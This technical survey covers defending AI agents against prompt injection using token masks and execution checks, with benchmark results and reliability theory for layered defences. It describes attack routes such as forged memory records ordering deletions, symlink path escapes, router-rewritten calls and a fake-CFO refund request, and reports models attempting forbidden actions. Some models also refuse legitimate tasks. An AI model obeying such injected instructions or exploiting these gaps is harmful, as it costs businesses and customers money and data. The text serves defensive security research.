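| Setting | Tasks completed, policy at every step | Tasks completed, policy at last step only | Attack success, last step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 44.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Slack | 66.7% | 35.5% | 1.6% |
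| Travel | 68.8% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Workspace | 51.7% | 42.9% | 0% |

The last-step version of CoDA works differently from a separate execution check, so this result isn't evidence against such a check. The last-step version forces the forbidden parts of a finished text into an allowed form and gives the model no further steps to adjust the rest. An execution check would refuse the call without changing its text, and the agent could then try again. The check could also consult the shop's ledger, which no version of CoDA does.

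The comparison shows that a diffusion model does better when it can adapt to a correction, but it provides little evidence that a late check is less secure. Attack success stayed at zero in three settings, and the Slack figure is consistent with a single breach in 62 scenarios. The Banking result is also hard to interpret, because the same last-step version completed 39.4% of Banking tasks under fixed attacks.

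### Bash commands under a grammar

NVIDIA's Bash study tested a mask on ordinary left-to-right models, but without an attacker. It measured how many of 299 tasks each of 13 small models completed. With the mask, the average pass rate rose from 62.5% to 75.2%. The weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved from 16.7% to 59.2%, while Qwen2.5-3B, which passed 74.6% of tasks without the mask, gained only one percentage point.

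The gains were largest for commands that filter or transform text. For complex shell constructs such as loops and chained commands, the average fell from 69.4% to 69.0%. The researchers concluded that the grammar for these was either too strict or too loose to help. Across all tasks, masking fixed 676 failures, but the models also failed 181 tasks that they had passed without it. Some of these regressions happened because the grammar excluded the model's preferred way of doing the task, even though it was valid.

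Part of this improvement came from checking syntax and retrying. A parser checked each command before it ran, and if it found an error, the system showed the error to the model and let the model rewrite the command without the mask. This is sensible for reliability, but it would be dangerous in a security control, because an attacker who could trigger a syntax error would get an unmasked command.

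The researchers generated their grammars from the programs' help texts, which describe what a program accepts. A grammar made this way for the download tool `curl` might allow hundreds of options, so the researchers point out that accepted commands are not necessarily safe. A developer could write stricter rules, such as requiring secure web addresses. The study provides good evidence that masks help small models write valid commands, but no evidence about how often they stop attacks.

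### Seven conditions for a capability

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, tested an execution check on larger left-to-right models. Before each tool call, the agent has to request a capability, and AGENTCAP issues one only if seven conditions hold:

1. AGENTCAP has not quarantined the agent.
2. The requested tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, have an acceptable source.
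4. The policy allows the purpose that the agent has declared.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid capabilities for any required earlier steps, such as checking the balance.
7. The new capability would not complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds.

A separate gateway then verifies the capability before it forwards the call. In the example banking policy, a payment capability lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

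The researchers ran AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another set of injection attacks, with and without this check:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without | Attack success with | Tasks completed under attack without | Tasks completed under attack with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
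| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

When there was no attack, the check reduced completed tasks by between 2.0 and 7.2 percentage points.

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only required the model to write a particular answer, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. The others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The researchers call these last two kinds "policy gaps rather than enforcement failures", which is a fair distinction, though a shop would lose money in either case.

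The researchers ran each condition once and left adaptive attackers to future work. They wrote the policies from the tool and task descriptions and froze them before the tests. A shop would know its own tools just as well, but it wouldn't have a complete list of its customers' requests in advance.

The trust score could also block legitimate payments. It starts at 0.8, the minimum for a payment in the example policy, and each refused request multiplies it by 0.7, so one refusal lowers it to 0.56. At the default rate of recovery, the agent would then need 79 normal results before it could make another payment. An attacker who can't steal money could still use an injected instruction to block payments to honest customers.

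### Attempted and executed calls

A successful attack on the model doesn't always cause harm, because the execution check may stop the call. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) measures the attack on the model and the check separately. The October 2026 version corrects the August version, which Leong says nobody should cite for its headline results.

In one test, a forged record in the agent's memory told it to delete files. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the deletion every time, GPT-4.1-mini attempted it in 99.4% of trials, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A gate outside the model rejected every attempt, so no files were deleted. That outcome follows from the gate's design, so only the attempt rates measure the models' behavior.

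A second test used real files. The agent's software held a capability for deleting files in one folder, and malicious content was meant to make the agent delete files elsewhere. The models made 83 such attempts, and none succeeded. In 34 of them, the path led through a symbolic link, an entry inside the folder that points to a location outside it. The check followed the link before deciding and refused all 34, which a check that only compared the text of the path would have allowed. As with parser disagreement, the check has to interpret a path the same way as the program that acts on it.

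When the malicious content named a file inside the permitted folder, the agent deleted something there in 31 of 42 trials. The capability covered those deletions, so the gate allowed them. This is like tricking the refund agent into giving an undeserved refund on the customer's own order.

Leong later found that a limit of 500 output tokens had cut off some of Claude Sonnet 5's calls. With a higher limit, legitimate deletions rose from 120 to 144 out of 150, and deletions induced by an attacker rose from 31 to 36 out of 42. Unfinished calls can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

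Results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. In another experiment, Leong applied three scoring rules to the same 14,294 trials with a simulated file system. The average attack success rate was 1.2% when only calls that named the protected folder counted, 12.9% when calls to delete a folder containing it also counted, and 20.2% when every deletion call counted.

Counting refused calls, on the other hand, can overstate the harm a check prevents. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes another check before execution, replayed runs of unguarded customer-service agents to find calls that its policy would have refused. Hundreds were invalid or out of order, but only 33 had executed and changed anything. Most of the refused calls would have done no harm without the check.

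Measuring only attack success can hide a check's effects. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which malicious text reached the agents in 211 of 212 sessions, but none of the three models pursued the attacker's goal, even without a check to stop them, so the checks made no difference to attack success. However, agents without a check made 57 changes they had no permission to make, while two different checks refused every such call. Agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks with the checks, succeeding in 60 of 68 sessions with one and 59 of 67 with the other, compared with 68 of 69 without a check. The permissions came from reference solutions, so some of the refused calls may have been reasonable alternatives to those solutions.

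A check also has to test for the relevant problem. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents retrieved a withdrawn policy from memory. A guardrail against dangerous shell commands left the rate of tool use at 17.2%, the same as with no defence.

### Tools the model can't see

Another approach is to hide forbidden tools from the model. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built a proxy for MCP servers that gives each agent only the tools its role permits, and checks the role again when the agent makes a call. Three models each did 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using a forbidden tool. These are the shares of tasks in which they chose one:

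| Model | All tools visible, no guidance | All tools visible, permitted tools listed in the prompt | Only permitted tools visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites the first column as the result of "prompt-only control", but the prompt in that condition contained no access rules. The fair comparison between instructions and enforcement is between the second and third columns, where the difference is much smaller for two of the models.

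In one task, which resembles the shop's problem, a user tells an analytics agent, "I'm the CFO", and asks it to override the access controls and refund $5,000. With all tools visible and no guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the payment company's refund tool.

However, the models had to choose a tool in every task. In a second experiment, Uppala let them call no tool. When its permitted tools couldn't satisfy a request, Claude Haiku 4.5 called none in 99% of cases, even with only the prompt as protection. Qwen called none in 35% of cases and Llama in 13%. Haiku also completed fewer than a fifth of the legitimate tasks in that experiment, so some of its refusals may have reflected a general tendency not to call tools.

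The zeros in the last column follow from the design, since a model that must pick from a list can't pick anything else. Any model would get the same zeros, as long as the proxy assigns each agent the right role. The second check is still necessary because a model can write the name of a tool it was never shown.

Lee and Lee found a similar pattern for data. The values of protected fields reached the agent's model in all 105 cases when a prompt told the model to protect them, but in none when software removed the fields from tool results first. However, the software missed protected values in all seven tests where they appeared outside the named fields. For the shop, a filter that removes the `customer_name` field would miss a name someone typed into a `note`.

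### Left-to-right agents with both controls

Three systems bring masks and checks closer together on left-to-right models. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks a tool call against a policy while the model is writing it and can look up live data during the check. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its prompt forbade this. Agent-C compared the payment method with the one on the order and blocked the call.

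Agent-C can go back and regenerate a single argument when it can read a model's token probabilities. Commercial providers don't reveal all of these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C rejects the whole call and asks for another, much as an execution check with retries would. Both versions obeyed the policy 100% of the time, while unguarded models averaged 37.8% (open) and 80.6% (commercial). Task completion also rose in almost all cases, for example from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The compliance results with commercial models suggest that perfect compliance doesn't require enforcement inside the decoder, though the two versions ran on different models.

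*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds a token mask to a deterministic check of each call. The mask blocks the tokens of forbidden calls and makes useful next steps more likely. The experiments tested whether agents followed written procedures, such as rules for booking business travel, not whether they resisted attackers.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) comes closest to testing a masked agent with an independent check under attack, using 15 open models. Its agent commits to a list of write actions before it reads any tool results. A mask then makes the model pick missing arguments from a list of candidates, or answer that none fits. Finally, ordinary code refuses any action whose recipient, amount or similar argument doesn't appear in the user's request.

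No attack on CapLite succeeded in 13,935 AgentDojo runs, or in smaller tests with two attacks aimed at its design. However, CapLite's final check would refuse a recipient the user hadn't stated whether or not a mask had limited the model's choice, so these results aren't evidence that the mask added security. CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, while undefended agents completed 50.2%. If a customer asked for a refund on "the lamp" without giving an order number, CapLite would have to ask for confirmation.

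In the same experiments, Xu and colleagues tested three defences in which the agent's own model writes the rules for what it may do. Attackers got past them on 14, 13 and 11 of the 15 models, respectively. Together with CoDA's results in Banking, these results are a good reason not to let a model write the refund policy without review.

### Comparing the results

The headline figures are hard to compare because the studies differ in where they enforce the rules, who wrote the policy and what the attacker could do:

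| Study | Where the rules apply | Source of the policy | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardei and colleagues | Decoder of a diffusion model | A model, with or without human revision | Fixed attacks, and one that adapts over up to 100 attempts |
| NVIDIA | Mask, then a syntax check | Help texts | None |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | Execution check | The researchers | Fixed attacks |
| Leong, file test | Execution check | The researcher | Fixed attacks |
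| Uppala | List of visible tools, then an execution check | The researcher | Fixed tasks |
| Kamath and colleagues | During writing, or on whole calls with retries | The researchers | Scripted malicious users |
| Anand and colleagues | Execution check, with an optional mask | Models, from written manuals | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Mask, then an execution check | Fixed rules applied to tool descriptions | Fixed attacks, including two aimed at the design |

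Results on the same benchmark can have different denominators. Xu and colleagues exclude 20 of AgentDojo's 949 attacks from their success rate because those attacks only ask for a sentence in the agent's answer. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use all 949. Their agents lost much less usefulness than CapLite's did, but they used larger models and wrote a policy for each setting by hand, so the difference doesn't show which check is better.

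None of the attackers in these experiments could change a call between the model and the executor, which a malicious router can do. Leong says the file test also left out race conditions, stolen capabilities and parser disagreements, among other things. Other researchers have measured parser disagreements and the time-of-check gap separately, but without a masked agent.

No published experiment appears to compare a mask alone, an execution check alone, both, and neither on the same left-to-right agent and policy against an adaptive attacker. CoDA includes an adaptive attacker, but its models don't generate text left to right and it has no separate execution check. CapLite uses both controls on a left-to-right model, but its main results measure the whole system rather than each control separately.

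## How much protection do two layers add?

A forbidden refund goes through only if the mask fails and the execution check then misses the same call. The mask fails, in this sense, whenever a forbidden call reaches the check, whether the mask was missing or wrong or something altered the call afterwards. The chance of both is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{mask fails}) \times P(\text{check misses} \mid \text{mask fails})$$

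The last factor is the check's miss rate on forbidden calls that got past the mask, which may be much higher than its miss rate on forbidden calls in general. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the better-known version of the rule, which multiplies the layers' ordinary miss rates and holds only if the layers fail independently. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the layers around an agent are independent enough for defence in depth to give real assurance.

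### A bound and its hidden assumption

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, prove a bound of this kind. Their first layer filters the model's input, for instance by deleting a stranger's order number from a message before the model reads it. A validator then tests whatever action the model proposes. The bound is

$$R \le r\,\bigl(q + (1-q)\,\delta\bigr)$$

- $R$ is the probability that a forbidden action takes effect.
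- $q$ is the probability that the filter leaves the forbidden material where the model can see it.
- $\delta$ is the highest probability that the model comes up with the forbidden action by itself when it can't see the material.
- $r$ is the highest probability that the validator lets a proposed violation through.

The bound assumes that the model always obeys forbidden material it can see, which is the worst case. The part in brackets therefore limits how often the model proposes a violation, and $r$ limits the fraction of those proposals that get through. With $q$ at 2%, $\delta$ at 0.1% and $r$ at 1%, the risk is at most 0.021%, or about 1 in 4,800.

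Alpay and Alpay proved this for input filters, but the same algebra works for masks. For a mask, $q$ is the chance that a call has no working mask, and $\delta$ is the chance that a forbidden call reaches the check even though the mask worked, perhaps because a router rewrote the call.

The rate $r$ applies to violations that get past the first layer, but a developer would normally estimate it by testing the validator on forbidden calls written for the purpose. That estimate assumes independence, because it is correct only if the validator misses both kinds of call equally often. Alpay and Alpay say that the factor $r$ requires an independent validator, but they didn't measure it because their experiments didn't include one. They tested only the filters, in 576 runs with two small models. Their combined filter removed all the forbidden material, and no attack succeeded. Putting markers around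 untrusted text removed nothing, and 43.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 37.5% without any defence.

### One shared fault

Suppose the mask fails once in 1,000 calls and the check misses 1% of forbidden calls. If the two are independent, both fail once in 100,000 calls. Now suppose that 5% of the mask's failures come from a fault that also defeats the check, such as a typing error in a policy file that both use. The check misses all of those and 1% of the rest:

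$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0595$$

Its miss rate on the calls that matter is 5.95%, and the joint risk is about six times as high as before. Improving the check hardly helps:

| Share of mask failures with a shared cause | Joint failures per million calls, check misses 1% of the rest | Joint failures per million calls, check misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 20 | 11 |
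| 5% | 60 | 51 |
| 20% | 208 | 201 |

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault defeats several layers at once. They quantify it with the beta factor, which is 5% in the example. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines the beta factor as the probability that a common cause defeats the other layers too. Once the beta factor exceeds the check's ordinary miss rate, the shop gains more by separating the layers than by improving either of them.

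Separation has a price, which depends on what the layers share:

| What both layers may use | A fault that would defeat both | What separating it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy file | Someone types 5,000 instead of 500 | Two files to update at every change |
| Schema | An update adds `destination_account`, and both accept it | Someone has to maintain the check's list of fields by hand |
| Parser | A library misreads an unusual number | A second library, and the risk that the two disagree |
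| Data source | The order database names the wrong owner | A second record of ownership, and a way to settle conflicts |
| Credentials | An attacker steals one key that can change both layers | Two sets of accounts and keys, and slower releases |
| Model | One injected message misleads the model that writes the policy and the model that judges the call | A second model's fees and delay |
| Author | One developer takes cents for dollars | A second developer's time |

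The mask and the check can use different code to interpret the rule, but the check and the executor must share one parse of the call.

Yang measured how much separation helps for models. The test compared a set of 174 text-matching rules with four models acting as judges, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. Judges from different companies were hardly more independent than judges from the same company.

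These figures count a referral to a human as a catch, and the sample was too small to prove that the rules and the judges fail independently. They also don't carry over directly to a mask and a check, which are both fixed rules and so may behave more like Yang's two judges for the $500 limit. For any kind of layer, its own miss rate doesn't show how much it adds to the others. In Yang's tests, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but the expanded rule set combined with three judges still missed exactly the same actions as before.

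### Programs written separately

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported a large test of whether using different developers avoids shared mistakes. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote the same program from one specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it was run on a million more.

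Each program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot to test for 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared faults with others. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs, and they say it doesn't make extra versions useless.

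Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the same specification. Their 48 accepted programs, in three languages, failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages that could be compared, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. A team that has one agent write the mask's rules and another write the check may therefore get less independence than it expects, even if the two use different languages. Still, taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

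Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why such coincidences are normal. For an input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers are a random sample, the probability that both their programs fail on a random input is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

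$E$ is the average over inputs, so the first term on the right is the value expected if the layers were independent. The second term measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if almost every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of refund requests involve a foreign currency. One programmer in ten handles these wrongly, and everyone gets the other requests right. Each program then fails on 0.1% of requests on average. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on one request in a million. In fact, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of requests, or one in 10,000.

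This model treats the programs as random draws from one population. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, shows that designs that differ on purpose can in theory do better than independence. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the idea to layers that detect attacks:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \operatorname{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

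Here $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ are the two layers' chances of missing a particular attack $x$, and $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are their averages. The covariance is negative if each layer tends to catch what the other misses. A mask and a check partly fit this description. The mask can't take account of a refund issued a second ago, but the check looks it up. If a router rewrites the call, the new call gets around the mask but still has to pass the check. If the limit itself is wrong, neither layer makes up for the other's miss.

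### When attackers choose the calls

All these averages depend on how often each kind of call occurs, and attackers choose which calls they send. If an attacker sends only foreign-currency requests, the chance that both programs fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A shop also runs two particular programs, not a pair drawn at random, so a request that gets past both will usually do so again. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders may exploit a newly found hole intensively until someone fixes it.

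Attackers can also search for such a hole. Even if each attempt had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, 100,000 different attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. The adaptive attacks in the CoDA tests showed how much searching can matter. Yang, whose test had no adaptive attacker, warns against treating near-independence as protection from an attack aimed at what both layers miss. Even with no one trying to evade them, the rules in that test missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for.

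Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates by category of attack. For the shop, the categories might be excessive amounts, other people's orders, repeated refunds and calls altered on the way. An attacker will use the category with the highest miss rate, so that rate matters more than the average.

To be 95% confident that both layers fail together on fewer than 1 in 100,000 attacks, the shop would need to test about 300,000 representative attacks without one joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical software requires.

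An easier method is to cause mask failures on purpose and see whether the check catches the forbidden calls. The shop could turn the mask off, load an altered tokenizer, or send calls that a router might have rewritten. If the check catches all of 300 forbidden calls from these tests, its miss rate for that mix of failures is probably below 1%. The tests have to include faults that might affect both layers, such as a wrong policy file, or the layers will look independent even if they aren't.

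### Switching checks on and off

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, measured what each of several execution checks contributes. They generated 2,000 artificial requests, including 1,093 attacks of eight kinds and 555 legitimate requests that the system should have permitted. The rest were harmless requests that broke a rule. Every request went through six combinations of checks:

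| Checks switched on | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Role permissions | 737 (67.4%) | 0 |
| Role permissions, and the data must belong to the requester's organisation | 790 (72.3%) | 0 |
| Full policy and a risk score | 815 (74.6%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Policy, risk score and identity | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Policy, risk score and attestation | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |
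| All of these | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |

The identity check verifies a signed credential. Attestation verifies that nobody has modified the program that will carry out the action.

The simple ownership rule, which resembles the shop's second rule, blocked 53 more attacks without refusing any legitimate request. The risk score and the rest of the policy blocked another 25 but caused all 26 wrongful refusals. Of those 25 attacks, a rule about how far to trust delegated requests blocked 15 and the risk score blocked 10.

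Identity and attestation blocked the same eight extra attacks, but every request with a bad credential in that test also had a modified program, so the overlap doesn't show that either check is redundant. When the test was repeated on ten sets of requests with the two faults assigned separately, 92 attacks with one or both faults got past the policy. The identity check caught 61 of them and attestation caught 58. Together they caught all 92, which follows from the design, since each attack had at least one fault that one of the checks could detect. The comparison still shows that test data that always combines two faults can hide the value of a second layer.

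The other 270 attacks got past every combination of checks. Each was a request for a permitted tool and permitted data within the requester's own organisation, so only the risk score could have flagged it. Even with every check on, 57.9% of attacks through the agent's memory and 46.6% of prompt injections succeeded. A stricter risk threshold would have blocked 92 more attacks but also 77 more legitimate requests. The shop is similarly vulnerable to undeserved refunds on a customer's own order, because they satisfy both the mask and the fixed rules.

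The study didn't include a token mask or a live model, and the researchers designed both the attacks and the policy. They also applied a simpler pair of rules to recorded attacks from AgentDojo. These rules blocked 523 of the 588 attacks that required an action with side effects (88.9%) and allowed every necessary call in 91 of 97 user tasks. One attack the rules missed sent a phishing link to a real colleague.

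### If the check is complete, why keep the mask?

If the check refuses every forbidden call, the joint risk is zero and the mask is redundant as a way to prevent forbidden refunds. This is a good reason to build the check first, and to choose it if a shop has time for only one layer. But nobody can be certain that a check is complete, and even a complete check may become incomplete at the next software update. Alpay and Alpay recommend controls both before and after the model writes, because early controls reduce the number of unsafe proposals and late ones stop the rest from taking effect.

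A mask also avoids retries. At the 10% error rate that .txt reported for the worst provider, getting 1,000 valid calls takes about 1,111 attempts, if retries fail as often as first attempts. At the best provider's 0.1%, it takes about 1,001.

The mask also limits the calls the model can send to the check. It allows 501 ways to write the amount, whereas an unmasked model could write `5e2`, a negative number or a number with 400 digits. An attacker who can influence only the model's input therefore has fewer ways to trigger a bug in the check. The check still has to handle every possible input, because a router can send anything.

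If the check has a fault, the mask limits the damage. Suppose an update accidentally removes the comparison with $500 from the check. A working mask still prevents the model from writing a $5,000 refund. The mask gives much less protection if the update removes the daily limit instead, unless the ledger reserves money before the server builds the mask.

Disagreement between the layers is a useful alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, which turned red whenever the programs gave different results. In the shop, a $700 refund that reaches the check means the mask is missing or wrong, or something changed the call afterwards. The shop can refuse the call, pause the agent and investigate. Without a mask, the same call might be an ordinary mistake by the model.

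### One policy, two pieces of code

Two enforcement points take more work than one. Shape of Code estimates that writing $N$ independent versions of a program costs about $N$ times as much as writing one. Every later change to the rules also has to reach both layers. If the shop lowers its limit to $300 and updates only the check, the model will keep proposing $400 refunds that the check refuses, which is inconvenient but safe. If it updates only the mask, a router can still obtain $500. If it raises the limit and updates only the check, the mask silently prevents legitimate refunds.

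The shop can avoid most of this by duplicating only the rules that are easy to mask, such as the permitted tools, the fields and the $500 limit. The check alone can enforce the daily total and the ban on second refunds. For the duplicated rules, a sensible compromise is to share one policy file but enforce it with separate code. One program reads the limit from the file and generates the schema for the mask. The check reads the limit from the same file but compares it with the amount in its own code. A change to the file then reaches both layers, while a bug in the mask engine or the schema generator doesn't affect the check.

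A wrong limit in the file would still defeat both layers, so a second person should approve changes to the file. Whoever writes the tests should work from the shop's written policy, not from the file. For example, a test to confirm that a $501 refund fails would catch a limit mistakenly set to $5,000. The shop should run this test on each layer separately, turning the mask off to test the check.

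Testing can also make the layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Knight and Leveson gave every program its own 200 acceptance tests so that a common set wouldn't filter out shared faults. The shop could likewise give each layer its own random tests, in addition to the same boundary cases for both.
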